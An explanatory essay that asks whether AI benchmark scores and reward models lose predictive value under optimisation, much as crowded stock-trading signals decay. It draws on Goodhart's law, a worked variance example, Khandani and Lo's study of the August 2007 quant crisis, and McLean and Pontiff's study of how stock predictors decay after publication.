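# Signal decay in crowded trading, and whether AI benchmarks and reward models decay the same way

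## What a signal is and how it loses predictive value

A signal is a measurable quantity that people use to predict something that matters more but is harder to observe. Stock traders treat a share's recent price moves as a signal of its next ones, and buyers of AI systems treat a test score as a signal of how well a system will do real work. Signals can stop working. Between 1998 and 2007, the return on one simple stock-trading strategy fell by more than three quarters while rival funds put money into similar strategies. AI developers compete on the scores they report for the same public tests, and some train their models with those tests in mind. Could a test score stop being a useful signal because many developers train for the test, much as a trading signal loses its value because many traders act on it?

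### Terms from trading and from AI

Alpha is the return an investment earns beyond what its risk would justify. A fund that makes 12% in a year when its risk would justify 8% has an alpha of four percentage points. One way to earn alpha is arbitrage, which in the strict sense means profiting from two different prices for the same thing. *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) gives an example in which changing dollars into yen and then into euros sometimes yields a different number of euros from changing dollars into euros directly. Suppose the route through yen yields 0.1% more. A trader who takes it buys yen and then euros, and each purchase slightly raises the price of the currency bought. This effect, called price impact, shrinks the gap that made the trade profitable. The more traders use the method, the smaller the gap each can expect to find.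 Statistical arbitrage is arbitrage in a looser sense. It is short-term trading of many securities at once, based on small statistical regularities in their prices, and it makes a profit only on average.

The fall over time in what a trading signal earns goes by the name of alpha decay. It is most pronounced, according to *Trading with the Devil* (2025), once a strategy becomes public knowledge. Crowding, meaning many actors acting on the same signal at the same time, is one cause, but a signal can also fade with nobody trading on it. Meng and Chen (2026) keep the two apart in a model of investors who use AI to trade on similar predictions. They write the half-life of a signal's alpha as

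h = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

where θ is the rate at which the signal would fade anyway and δ is the extra decay that the AI-driven investors cause by trading. If θ is 10% a month, the half-life is about seven months. Add a δ of another 10% and it drops to three and a half. Someone who sees only the shorter half-life cannot tell which of the two rates went up, so a shrinking return is not by itself evidence of crowding.

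In AI, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. A reward model is an AI model that the developer trains to predict human raters' judgements of a language model's outputs, and its predictions then guide the language model's further training (TDWI, 2026).

Training against a score can therefore mean two different things. With a reward model, the training procedure automatically adjusts the language model in whatever direction raises the score. With a benchmark, people usually look at the score and decide what to change. In a lecture on how developers evaluate language models, Lambert tells students that every training decision in his course, from the mix of data to the version that ships, is "made off benchmark numbers". A developer who works this way optimises for the benchmark without training on its questions. Developers can also train on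 the questions themselves, either on purpose or because a web crawl happened to collect them. The presence of benchmark questions in training data is called contamination.

### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that such a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". He later described this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation (*Goodhart's law*, reposted on a blog in 2018). He had observed that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that governments had chosen as targets, although the oil shock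 and the inflation of 1973 and 1974 might have upset any monetary relationship.

Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is broader than Goodhart's, which concerned a correlation between a quantity that officials could steer and another that they cared about. His law does not apply when the target is itself the thing people care about. Davies, in the essay *goodhart as epistemologist*, gives the example of a thermostat, which both measures and targets a room's temperature without making temperature a bad measure of warmth. The law does apply to benchmarks and reward models, because benchmarks stand in for useful ability and reward models for human approval.

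*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that pursuing a proxy can break its link with the goal.

The *regressional* variant can occur without misconduct. An employer who hires the top scorer out of a thousand applicants selects partly for skill and partly for luck, so the new hire will probably be less able than the score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

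In the *extremal* variant, a relationship that held over the ordinary range fails at the extremes. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its highest readings stop tracking storm damage.

The *causal* variant arises when acting on a measurement changes what it measured. If someone uses a map of wind speeds to find the windiest valley and builds many windmills there, the windmills slow the wind and make the map wrong. Price impact, in which a trade itself moves the price, is similar.

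The *adversarial* variant arises from other people's aims. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so some people bred cobras to kill. Later work extends the classification to many optimisers acting on one another.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats benchmarks and reward models as related cases of one proxy problem, but it calls the four variants "candidate analogues, not diagnoses". A benchmark score that overstates a model's ability is compatible with all four. Matching an AI failure to one of them requires evidence of the mechanism, such as a leaked question or a test item well outside the range on which anyone had checked the scoring.

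### Level, rank and profit

People who complain that a signal has gone bad may mean that its readings are inflated, that it no longer ranks things correctly, or that using it is no longer worthwhile. Any one of these can be true without the others.

A signal's predictive value is how strongly it still correlates with what it should predict. If an examiner adds ten marks to every paper in a school exam, the marks are inflated but the ranking of pupils doesn't change, so the exam keeps its predictive value. If the examiner instead sells the answers to a few pupils, the average mark hardly moves, but the ranking becomes less accurate and the exam loses predictive value.

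A signal can also stop being profitable while remaining accurate. When a company reports strong sales, the figure is still a good sign of the company's health after every trader has read it. But the traders' buying has already raised the share price, so the figure no longer predicts the share's future return, and buying on the news earns nothing extra.

For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to a trader's profit is the advantage it gains over rivals by training for a test. If every developer gains the same five points, that advantage disappears, but the ranking stays the same, so customers who rely on it lose nothing.

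### A worked example

Suppose that a model's benchmark score is the sum of two parts, its true ability A and its exploitation E. Exploitation here means everything that lifts the score without lifting ability: leaked questions, practice on the test's format, a lucky choice of which version to submit. Suppose also that A and E are independent across developers. The correlation between score and ability is then

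√( Var(A) / (Var(A) + Var(E)) )

where Var, the variance, measures how widely developers differ. Averages do not appear in the formula at all.

In the starting case, ability has a variance of 1 and exploitation has a variance of 0.25, so the correlation between score and ability is √(1/1.25), or 0.89. The table shows three ways this case might change. Its last column gives the chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen models also has more ability, assuming normal distributions. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

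| Case | Variance of ability | Variance of exploitation | Correlation of score with ability | Higher scorer is abler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 85% |
| All developers exploit more, by the same amount | 1 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 85% |
| Developers come to differ widely in exploitation | 1 | 4 | 0.45 | 65% |
| Abilities bunch together | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 68% |

In the second row, the inflated exam, every score goes up, perhaps by a great deal, but the ranking is as good as before. This qualifies the common claim, made in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), that a benchmark's correlation with the underlying capability weakens once developers optimise for it. In this example, the correlation weakens only if some developers optimise more than others.

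*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) studies prediction models that are trained on honest data and then applied to people who manipulate their inputs at a cost. If the cost rises with the square of the manipulation, the resulting bias is proportional to the sum of the squared weights in the model, because people shift each input in proportion to its weight and the model then multiplies that shift by the same weight. If manipulation costs everyone the same, all predictions are inflated by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change.

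But some people can usually fake a signal more easily than others. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ both in the trait an observer wants to know about and in how easily they can fake it. As the stakes rise, their behaviour reveals more about their ability to fake and less about the trait. The third row of the table illustrates this, assuming that each developer's exploitation equals the stakes multiplied by its skill at gaming tests. If the stakes quadruple, the standard deviation of exploitation rises from 0.5 to 2 and its variance from 0.25 to 4. The correlation halves, although no developer's skill at gaming has changed. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) uses a related model to show that someone who allocates rewards based on such data can do better by committing to respond to it less.

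The table's last row involves no extra gaming. Developers have become more alike in ability, so the same amount of exploitation now accounts for most of the remaining differences in score. Something like this may be happening in practice. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studied ratings from LM Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two models. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61% and the gap to the 50th by 66%. In the table's last row, the spread of scores (their standard deviation) falls by 47%, so the example is plausible. The match is only rough, because the paper measured ratings, not true ability, and if the list grew longer, that alone would bring 10th place closer to first. The paper also found that some developers kept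 lasting strengths in particular categories, such as creative writing, which a single overall rating hides.

A benchmark can also lose its power to rank models by becoming too easy. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models a score much as the example above does, as the sum of true quality, a systematic wedge and random noise, but divides the noise by the benchmark's validity. A test item adds most to validity when its difficulty is near the level of the best models, and less once it has leaked or become too easy for them. Halving validity quadruples the variance of the noise. At the table's starting point, with all of E counted as noise, that would cut the correlation from 0.89 to 0.71. The extreme case is saturation, where the best models score so near the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates them.

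A correlation across all models can hide trouble among the top few, which are the ones buyers look at. With bell-shaped errors the damage is mild. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that it can be far worse when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not negligible. If that tail is a power law thicker than the goal's own, the measure and the goal are *negatively* correlated among the highest readings. On a leaderboard, the top ten would then be mostly the most extreme exploiters. The assumption that A and E are independent may also fail, since a skilled developer could be good at both. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and finds that when goal and error both have light tails, dependence between them does not change the nature of the effect. For a heavy-tailed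 error, it constructs a case of overoptimisation, in which pushing the proxy too far fails to improve the goal or makes it worse.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested for exploitation in real scores. It estimated models' capabilities separately from benchmarks that developers optimise for and benchmarks that they do not, then compared the difference with those produced by random splits of the same benchmarks. It found no statistically significant sign of optimisation or selective reporting, with p-values from 0.1 to 0.37, but a test with 19 benchmarks could easily have missed a moderate effect.

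### The trading analogy in existing research

Nobody appears to have tested the analogy with trading directly. Finance researchers compare a strategy's return with the amount of money following it, but searches in late 2026 found no similar study that measures whether a benchmark's predictive value falls as more developers train for it. Several works come close. Esposito and Zhang describe benchmark signals that depreciate, but in their model the depreciation comes mainly from the progress of the best AI models and the exposure of test items, not from the number of developers. Raman and colleagues use "crowded frontier" to mean models that perform alike. They also describe a model by Chen, Zhang and Hardt, from earlier in 2026, in which developers tune their AI models strategically for a benchmark. Chen, Zhang and Hardt use it to study whether the resulting ranking still follows true quality.

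Frankel and Kartik's *Muddled Information* may contain the theoretical result closest to crowding. It shows that letting more people observe an action can make the action less informative to those who were already watching. In AI, the crowd would be customers and investors who all choose by the same benchmark and so raise the stakes of doing well on it. This crowd is different from the rival developers in the original question, and either could exist without the other.

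A direct test would have to vary the number of developers who train for a benchmark, hold constant how hard each one trains, and compare the scores with an independent measure of ability. Ordinary leaderboard data cannot separate the effect of more developers from the effect of more effort, because when more developers train for a benchmark, each one usually trains harder. Finance has better records, with decades of daily prices from before and after a strategy became popular.

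## A contrarian stock strategy, 1995 to 2007

The contrarian strategy buys the stocks that did worst the day before and bets against the ones that did best. It comes from two 1990 papers, one by Lehmann and one by Lo and MacKinlay. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) simulates it on US common stocks priced between $5 and $2,000, from January 1995 to August 2007. Several hedge funds had just lost a great deal of money in a single week and would not discuss their trades, so Khandani and Lo used the strategy as a stand-in for those trades. The simulation also shows the strategy's return year by year, which fell by more than three quarters between 1998 and 2007.

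### How buying losers makes money

Every day the strategy gives each stock a weight

w = −(1/N) × (R − M)

where N is the number of stocks, R is the stock's return the day before and M is the average return of all N stocks on that day. A stock that lagged the average gets a positive weight, and the strategy buys it. A stock that beat the average gets a negative weight, and the strategy sells it short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, at a profit if the price has dropped. The weights add up to zero. Purchases and short sales therefore match, and a move in the whole market roughly cancels out.

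If three stocks returned +3%, 0% and −3% yesterday, their average return is zero and the weights are −0.01, 0 and +0.01. Scaled up, the strategy shorts $100 of the first stock and buys $100 of the third. Today the first stock returns −0.3%, the second 0% and the third +0.3%, so the strategy makes 30 cents on each of its two positions, or 60 cents in total. Khandani and Lo divide the profit by the money on the long side only, here $100, which gives a return of 0.6%. They chose this because US rules required an ordinary investor to put up at least $100 of capital for such a pair of positions. If the two stocks had moved another 0.3% in yesterday's direction, the strategy would have lost 0.6%.

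Yesterday's losers may recover because investors overreacted to bad news, or because somebody had to sell a large block of shares in a hurry and pushed the price down. In the second case, whoever bought the shares got a discount and profited when the price recovered after the selling stopped. Professional market makers make their money from such discounts, and Khandani and Lo treat the strategy as a crude form of market making. Even if no stock overreacts, the strategy can profit when some stocks respond to news a day later than others, because it buys the laggards just before they catch up.

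### Thirteen years of returns

In 1995 the strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in simulation, or 345% over a 250-day year without compounding. Nobody earned that in practice, since the simulation ignores trading costs and assumes adjusting positions in 4,781 stocks every day, which Khandani and Lo say was not feasible at the time. They used the strategy as a yardstick, so the change in its return from year to year matters more than the level.

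| Year | Average daily return | Standard deviation of daily returns | Sharpe ratio | Leverage needed to match 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.38% | 0.40% | 53.87 | – |
| 1996 | 1.17% | 0.48% | 38.26 | – |
| 1997 | 0.88% | 0.68% | 20.46 | – |
| 1998 | 0.57% | 0.84% | 10.62 | 2.00 |
| 1999 | 0.44% | 1.02% | 6.81 | 2.57 |
| 2000 | 0.44% | 1.68% | 4.17 | 2.56 |
| 2001 | 0.31% | 1.43% | 3.46 | 3.63 |
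| 2002 | 0.45% | 0.98% | 7.25 | 2.52 |
| 2003 | 0.21% | 0.54% | 5.96 | 5.53 |
| 2004 | 0.37% | 0.53% | 11.07 | 3.04 |
| 2005 | 0.26% | 0.46% | 8.85 | 4.40 |
| 2006 | 0.15% | 0.52% | 4.47 | 7.76 |
| 2007 (to August) | 0.13% | 0.72% | 2.79 | 8.96 |

The return fell by 77% from 1998 to 2007, and by 91% from 1995 to 2007. It rose in some years, from 0.31% to 0.45% in 2002 and from 0.21% to 0.37% in 2004.

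The Sharpe ratio, which measures return per unit of risk, was even less steady. It is the average return divided by its standard deviation, scaled up to a year. It fell from 10.62 in 1998 to 2.79 in 2007, but in 2004 it was 11.07. Between 1998 and 2004 the average return had fallen by a third, and the standard deviation of daily returns had fallen by slightly more. Four volatile days in August also lowered the 2007 ratio considerably. Without them it is about 4.8 by a rough calculation, close to the 2006 figure. The size of the decay therefore depends a good deal on whether one uses the average return or the Sharpe ratio, and on which years one compares.

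The last column of the table shows leverage, which here means a fund's long and short positions added together and divided by its own capital. A fund with $100 long, $100 short and $100 of capital is at 2 to 1. With only $25 of capital behind the same positions, it is at 8 to 1, and each gain or loss is four times as large relative to its capital. To earn in 2007 what 2 to 1 had earned in 1998, a fund needed almost 9 to 1. These ratios are calculated rather than reported by funds, but they look realistic. A follow-up paper, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?: Evidence from Factors and Transactions Data* (Khandani and Lo, 2008), describes leverage between 4 to 1 and 10 to 1 as quite common among funds of this type. Leverage also helps explain why money kept flowing into the strategy as its unleveraged return shrank, since investors saw the leveraged return, which fell much less.

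Nearly all the profit came from small companies. Khandani and Lo sorted the stocks into ten groups by market value and ran the strategy within each. In 1995 the group of smallest companies earned 3.57% a day and the group of largest earned 0.04%, while the second and third largest groups lost a little. The average for all stocks therefore mainly describes signal decay among smaller companies. In the group of largest companies, the strategy did not average more than 0.14% a day in any year from 1995 to 2007.

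### Was it competition?

Khandani and Lo compare the falling return with the growth of hedge funds. In TASS, a hedge-fund database, funds in the two categories that cover this kind of trading held more than $160 billion at the start of 2007, an all-time high. The average fund in these categories grew from $62 million in January 1994 to $229 million in July 2007. They argue that more funds with more money must mean more competition and lower profits, and they regard the falling return as confirmation.

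That is a weak test, because it compares thirteen yearly figures that mostly fall with thirteen that rise, and anything else that grew between 1995 and 2007 would line up about as well. The $160 billion is also a loose measure of the crowd. Much of it belonged to managers who pick stocks by studying companies and may hold them for months. It also leaves out some funds, because reporting to TASS is voluntary and many of the funds that made headlines in August 2007 did not report to it. By Meng and Chen's formula for the half-life of alpha, the fall from 0.57% to 0.13% in nine years implies a half-life of about four years, or total decay of about 16% a year. The calculation does not separate the decay caused by crowding from the decay caused by everything else.

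Khandani and Lo name several other causes: trading technology improved, small investors placed fewer orders, share prices became less volatile, and US exchanges switched from fractions of a dollar to decimal prices. The two 1990 papers had also described the strategy, and publication alone can attract money to a signal.

Decimal pricing arrived in 2001, so it does not explain the earlier drop in the return from 1.38% to 0.44%. Falling volatility is also a poor explanation for that drop. Market making usually earns more when prices swing more, yet between 1995 and 2000 the strategy's own daily swings grew fourfold while its return shrank. Both causes are plausible after 2000, when the return fell by another 70%, but falling volatility is hard to separate from crowding. Traders who buy what others are selling and sell what others are buying reduce price swings, so Khandani and Lo suggest that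 the growth of such trading may itself have reduced volatility.

The size groups offer better evidence for competition than the total does. A large fund can't put much money into tiny companies without moving their prices, so one would expect funds to crowd first into slightly larger companies. In the fourth-smallest group, the return fell from 1.62% in 1995 to 0.14% in 2000, and in the fifth-smallest it fell from 1.07% to 0.03%. The smallest group still earned 2.58% in 2000, but its return fell to 0.57% by 2007. A cause that affected the whole market equally, such as volatility, would not easily produce this order. Better trading technology might, if traders applied it to mid-sized companies first. New technology and new competitors also tended to arrive together.

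#### How much was bid-ask bounce?

Part of the measured return may have come from an effect called bid-ask bounce rather than from changes in what the stocks were worth. Dealers buy a stock at one price (the bid) and sell it at a higher one (the ask), and the last trade of the day may take place at either. If yesterday's last trade was at the bid and today's is at the ask, the recorded price goes up even though the company's value hasn't changed, and a strategy that buys losers seems to have predicted a recovery. The effect was potentially large in 1995, because prices on most exchanges then moved in steps of 12.5 cents. The average stock in the smallest group cost $11.07, so the narrowest possible gap between bid and ask was 1.1% of its price.

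For a rough estimate, suppose that the value of a small stock changes at random with a daily standard deviation of 3%, and that its last trade is equally likely to be at the bid or the ask. If the gap between bid and ask is 1.1%, bounce alone gives the strategy a return of about 0.26% a day. If the gap is 5%, bounce gives about 3.3%, nearly all of the 3.57% that Khandani and Lo measured for the smallest companies. How much of the return came from bounce therefore depends almost entirely on how wide the gap was, and small, rarely traded stocks tend to have wide gaps.

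Khandani and Lo respond that the strategy supplies liquidity, so on average it would earn the bid-ask gap instead of paying it. That holds for a trader who posts an offer to buy at the bid and waits for a seller. A fund that has to trade at once pays the gap, so it can't earn the apparent profit from the bounce.

This makes the switch to decimals hard to classify. Exchanges had already halved the minimum price step to 6.25 cents in 1997, and the switch cut it to one cent. A smaller step lets the gap shrink, and the measured return with it, even without crowding. But according to the follow-up paper, decimal pricing also brought hedge funds into market making. To jump ahead of an official market maker, a fund had to offer a price one step better, and after 2001 that step was one cent.

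#### Later studies

Later research supports a role for competition but doesn't measure its effect on this strategy. In *Have capital market anomalies attenuated in the recent era of high liquidity*, Chordia, Subrahmanyam and Tong (2014) studied a range of anomalies, which are patterns in stock returns that standard theories of risk do not explain. Trading on a portfolio of these anomalies earned about half as much after decimalization as before. They link the decline to hedge-fund assets, the amount of short selling and trading volume. According to a Goizueta Business School summary, *Increased trading activity and declining returns*, the study included reversals, but the halving is an average over all the anomalies.

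Hanson and Sunderam use a better measure of the crowd in *The Growth and Limits of Arbitrage*. They infer how much money follows a strategy from which stocks investors sell short, since a fund that trades on a signal shorts the stocks that the signal ranks worst. By this measure, the money in two popular strategies, value and momentum, grew a great deal from the late 1980s, and the growth lowered their returns. Value strategies buy stocks that are cheap relative to company accounts, and momentum strategies buy stocks that have been rising for months. Neither strategy bets on one-day reversals, and economists still dispute how much hedge funds affected even these two.

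*Short Term Reversals and the Efficiency of Liquidity Provision* compares returns before and after 2000 for a version of the strategy that buys the previous month's losers. Returns fell among large, medium and small companies, and in the later period only the very smallest companies still gave a return distinguishable from zero. Bounce matters less here because one bid-ask gap is small compared with a month's price movement, so the decline in reversals was probably not just an effect of how prices were recorded. *Reversals and the returns to liquidity provision*, a set of 2024 slides by Dai, Medhat and colleagues, also describes reversals as much weaker since decimalization and fairly weak outside the smallest companies.

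This evidence makes it likely that competition caused a substantial part of the decline. Cheaper and faster trading is a rival explanation, but it also helped competitors get in. Any precise estimate of competition's share of the decline would be a guess.

### The week of August 6, 2007

The effect of crowding in August 2007 is easier to see because it happened within days. Losses on US mortgages had been spreading through credit markets all summer, but stock funds that balanced long and short positions had little to do with mortgages. The table compares the strategy's performance that week with that of the S&P 500 index of large US companies. For the leveraged version, Khandani and Lo used a ratio of 8 to 1, close to the 2006 ratio in the earlier table, because fund managers could not yet have known how 2007 would turn out.

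| Date | Strategy | Strategy at 8 to 1 leverage | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, August 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday, August 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday, August 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday, August 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday, August 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

From Tuesday to Thursday the strategy lost 6.85%, or 7.6 standard deviations based on its 2006 returns. With 8 to 1 leverage, it lost more than a quarter of its capital. On Friday it recovered most of the loss. A fund that kept its positions the same size all week would have lost 1.72%, but many funds had cut theirs by Thursday, some because their lenders insisted, and missed much of the rebound. Newspapers reported month-to-date losses of 5% to 30% at some of the most consistently successful funds.

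Khandani and Lo explain the week with their "unwind hypothesis", that one or more large funds sold their stock portfolios in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgages. To close its positions, such a fund has to sell the stocks it owns, which lowers their prices, and buy back the stocks it has shorted, which raises theirs. Any other fund with similar positions loses money on both, although nothing has happened to the companies. Some of these funds then hit their risk limits and close positions too, which moves prices further in the same directions.

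Several details fit this explanation. The market as a whole rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so a general flight from stocks can't have caused the losses. Losses were heavy in the middle size groups, where Khandani and Lo expect large funds to do most of this trading. The strategy lost 9.33% in three days in the fourth-smallest group, but it made money on all three days in the smallest companies, which big funds mostly avoid. The quick recovery also suggests that selling pressure had moved prices, since bad news about the companies would have left prices lower.

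This could have happened without a faulty signal. Khandani and Lo imagine a popular strategy with no predictive power, which buys stocks with odd identification numbers and shorts those with even ones. If one large fund closed such a portfolio quickly, every other fund that held it would lose money, in proportion to the size and speed of the sale. The losses come from the overlap between portfolios, and funds that look for patterns in the same historical data, often with the same commercial software, tend to end up with similar portfolios.

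The same strategy had been almost unaffected by an earlier crisis, in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its bonds and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management came close to collapse. The strategy earned 0.96% on the day of the default and 1.04% on the day the fund lost $550 million. It lost 1.62% on August 31 but made 6.59% the next day. Khandani and Lo suggest that in 1998 fewer firms combined bond trading with this kind of stock trading, less money followed such strategies, and funds used less leverage.

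Khandani and Lo test the hypothesis in a follow-up paper, published in the *Journal of Financial Markets* in 2011, using records of about 805 million individual trades made between July and September 2007. They first check whether funds were closing portfolios built on well-known stock-picking measures, such as a company's book value relative to its share price. If so, the stocks that ranked highest or lowest on those measures should have traded unusually heavily. Five such measures accounted for more than 10% of the differences in trading volume between stocks in early August, but never more than 5% before July. Khandani and Lo conclude that the selling began in July, weeks before the losses that made the news.

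Khandani and Lo also ran a much faster version of the contrarian strategy, which buys the losers of the last five minutes and shorts the winners. In late July it gained between 0.04% and 0.07% per five-minute interval. On August 8 it lost an average of 0.19%, which means that prices kept moving in the same direction instead of reversing. They used this strategy to trace a short wave of selling to between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m. on August 1, and a longer one to August 6, from the opening of the market until about 1 p.m. They suspect that the losses grew so large on August 8 because hedge funds that had been acting as market makers stopped buying. Unlike official market makers, hedge funds have no duty to keep trading in bad times.

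Even that week, the previous day's losing stocks recovered for investors who could wait a few days. A portfolio based on price moves of August 8 lost 3.99% in one day, but after five days it was up 8.20% without leverage. So the signal had more predictive value than usual over a slightly longer period. Many funds could not use it because, at 8 to 1 leverage, a few bad days had already forced them to sell.

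All of this evidence is indirect, according to both papers. Khandani and Lo never saw a fund's trading records, and they can't say who sold first or why. It could have been one fund in trouble, or several that each decided to take less risk without realising how many others held the same stocks. Either way, the week was connected to the long decline before it, because funds had borrowed more to keep up their shrinking returns, and their larger positions made any hurried sale more damaging to the others. Such a week would have been less likely if all the funds had borrowed less, but each fund does better by keeping its own leverage high while the others cut theirs. Khandani and Lo compare this to the prisoner's dilemma and doubt that any agreement to borrow less would last without someone to enforce it.

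## Ninety-seven stock predictors before and after publication

The contrarian strategy is only one case of decay. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) covers 97 strategies. Each trades on a signal that an academic paper had shown to predict stock returns, such as a company's book value relative to its share price, its recent share issues or a change in analysts' recommendations. Finance researchers call these signals predictors, anomalies or factors. The papers came out in many different years, so the effect of publication doesn't coincide with any single event, such as the switch to decimal prices.

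For each predictor, McLean and Pontiff sort US stocks every month, buy the fifth that should do best according to the original paper and short the fifth that should do worst. They then compare three periods: the original paper's sample, which averages 323 months; the time from the end of that sample to journal publication, which averages 56 months; and the time from publication to the end of the study in 2013, which averages 156 months.

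The average strategy earned 0.582% a month in the sample period of its original study. Compared with that period, it earned 0.150 percentage points (26%) less a month between the end of the sample and publication, and 0.337 points (58%) less after publication.

### Separating luck from trading

Researchers have tried many possible predictors on the same historical prices. Some look good by luck, and journals tend to publish the ones that look good. Luck doesn't carry over to new data, so the part of the return that came from luck should disappear when the original data end, even if no trader has heard of the predictor. The 26% fall is an upper bound on this statistical bias, because papers circulate as drafts for years before publication. Some traders read the drafts, and their trading may have caused part of the fall.

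After publication, returns are lower both because the luck is gone and because informed traders have taken some of the profit. McLean and Pontiff subtract the 26% decline before publication from the 58% decline after it, which gives 32 percentage points as a lower bound on the effect of trading. Suppose a strategy earned 100 in the original data, of which 15 was luck. Early readers take 11 before publication, which leaves 74. By some years after publication, traders have taken 43 in all, which leaves 42. The subtraction gives 32 rather than 43 because it leaves out the 11 that early readers took.

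A third possibility is that the return pays investors for bearing a risk. Publication should then change nothing, since investors who learn about the return have no reason to trade on it. McLean and Pontiff can reject both this as the whole explanation and the idea that returns disappear entirely after publication.

The bounds are estimates. The standard errors give a rough 95% range of 0% to 52% for the fall before publication and 28% to 88% for the fall after publication. The difference between the two falls is statistically significant (p = 0.024), but its size depends on how it is calculated. All percentages in this table are relative to the return in the original data.

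| Calculation | Fall before publication | Fall after publication | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main regression | 25.8% | 57.9% | 32.1 points |
| Simple averages of the strategies' returns | 30.9% | 54.6% | 23.7 points |
| Regression that removes changes common to all strategies in a month | 30.8% | 53.3% | 22.5 points |

A substantial difference remains in the last row, which accounts for the possibility that returns would have fallen without any publications because trading became cheaper for everyone. This calculation may remove too much, because it also takes out any crowding that affected all 97 strategies at once.

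The timing of the decline counts slightly against luck as the explanation. A fluke should vanish in the first month of new data, yet returns in the first year after the original data ended were about the same as before. Monthly returns were then more than 0.2 points lower until two years after publication. The shortfall grew to 0.41 points in the third year after publication and 0.43 in the fourth, shrank to 0.21 in the fifth, and averaged 0.34 after that. The delay looks more like the result of traders gradually learning about the predictors. But the yearly estimates are noisy, and a strategy that has done well recently tends to keep doing well for a while, which could hide the end of a lucky run.

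### Signs that traders read the papers

Like Hanson and Sunderam, McLean and Pontiff use short selling to detect traders who follow a signal. In the original data, short interest, the fraction of a company's shares that investors have sold short, was 0.14 percentage points higher among the stocks to short in each portfolio than among the stocks to buy. After publication the gap was about three times as wide. But short selling grew across the whole market in these decades, and a general tripling would also have tripled the gap. Trading volume gives cleaner evidence. Adjusted for the general growth in trading, it rose by 19% in the affected stocks after publication.

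A strategy's returns also moved with a different group of strategies after publication. Before publication, a strategy typically gained about 0.75% when the other unpublished strategies gained 1%, and its return was unrelated to those of published strategies. After publication, it gained about 0.64% for each 1% gain on the other published strategies, and its link to unpublished ones nearly disappeared. Funds that follow several published strategies explain this change, because they push the returns of all those strategies in the same direction whenever they add money or, as in August 2007, cut positions. Luck in the original data doesn't explain why these relationships would change at publication.

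Returns held up better in stocks that are costly to trade or risky to hold. After publication, strategies earned more if they relied on smaller companies, stocks with a wide bid-ask gap, or stocks with large price swings that a fund can't offset by holding something else. Traders have good reason to avoid these stocks, so their behaviour explains the pattern more easily than luck does. The same pattern existed before publication, which McLean and Pontiff take as a sign that some traders already knew about the predictors.

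McLean and Pontiff also found that strategies with higher original returns lost more after publication, and they suggest that traders went after the most profitable ones first. This is weak evidence that trading caused the extra loss, because the best results in any collection of noisy measurements owe the most to luck and should fall furthest anyway. In their regression, each extra percentage point of original monthly return went with an extra fall of 0.53 points before publication and 0.55 points after it, so nearly all of the extra loss came before the papers appeared. Publication itself lowered the returns of strong and weak strategies by about the same amount, roughly 0.17 points a month.

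### The dispute over luck

Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, put much more weight on luck. They rebuilt 72 published strategies and found that the Sharpe ratio, the return per unit of risk, fell by 43% on average after publication. Their journal version, *When do systematic strategies decay?* (2022), gives a figure of about 50%. They then looked for features, known before publication, that predicted how far a strategy's Sharpe ratio would fall.

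The publication date explained 30% of the differences. With each later year of publication, the expected fall grew by five percentage points. This fits both accounts, since hedge funds may have become quicker to copy a paper, and researchers may have run out of real predictors and turned to flukes. Signs of overfitting (fitting a rule to accidents in past data) explained another 15%. Strategies fell further if their formulas had more steps or if their original profits depended on a few stocks. Measures of how easily a fund could trade the strategy explained almost none of the rest. Falck and colleagues also found that returns dropped very fast, starting about a year and a half before publication, and they wonder whether investors could have put money in so quickly.

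Their test of competition is not strong. It uses the size and liquidity of the stocks and how long the strategy holds them, which indicate how much money could follow a strategy rather than how much did. When Falck and colleagues tested each measure alone, two based on company size did predict the fall. The falls were larger among larger companies, as competition implies. With about 60 usable strategies and several overlapping explanations, it is hard to tell these influences apart.

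Data from before the original study offer a more direct test of luck, because nobody can trade on a paper before it is written. Linnainmaa and Roberts tried this in 2018 with 36 predictors based on company accounts. Jacobs and Müller (2018) report in *Anomalies across the globe* that the average return, adjusted for market risk, was about 60% lower both before and after the original study period than during it. If these predictors are typical, luck explains the whole decline and trading explains none of it.

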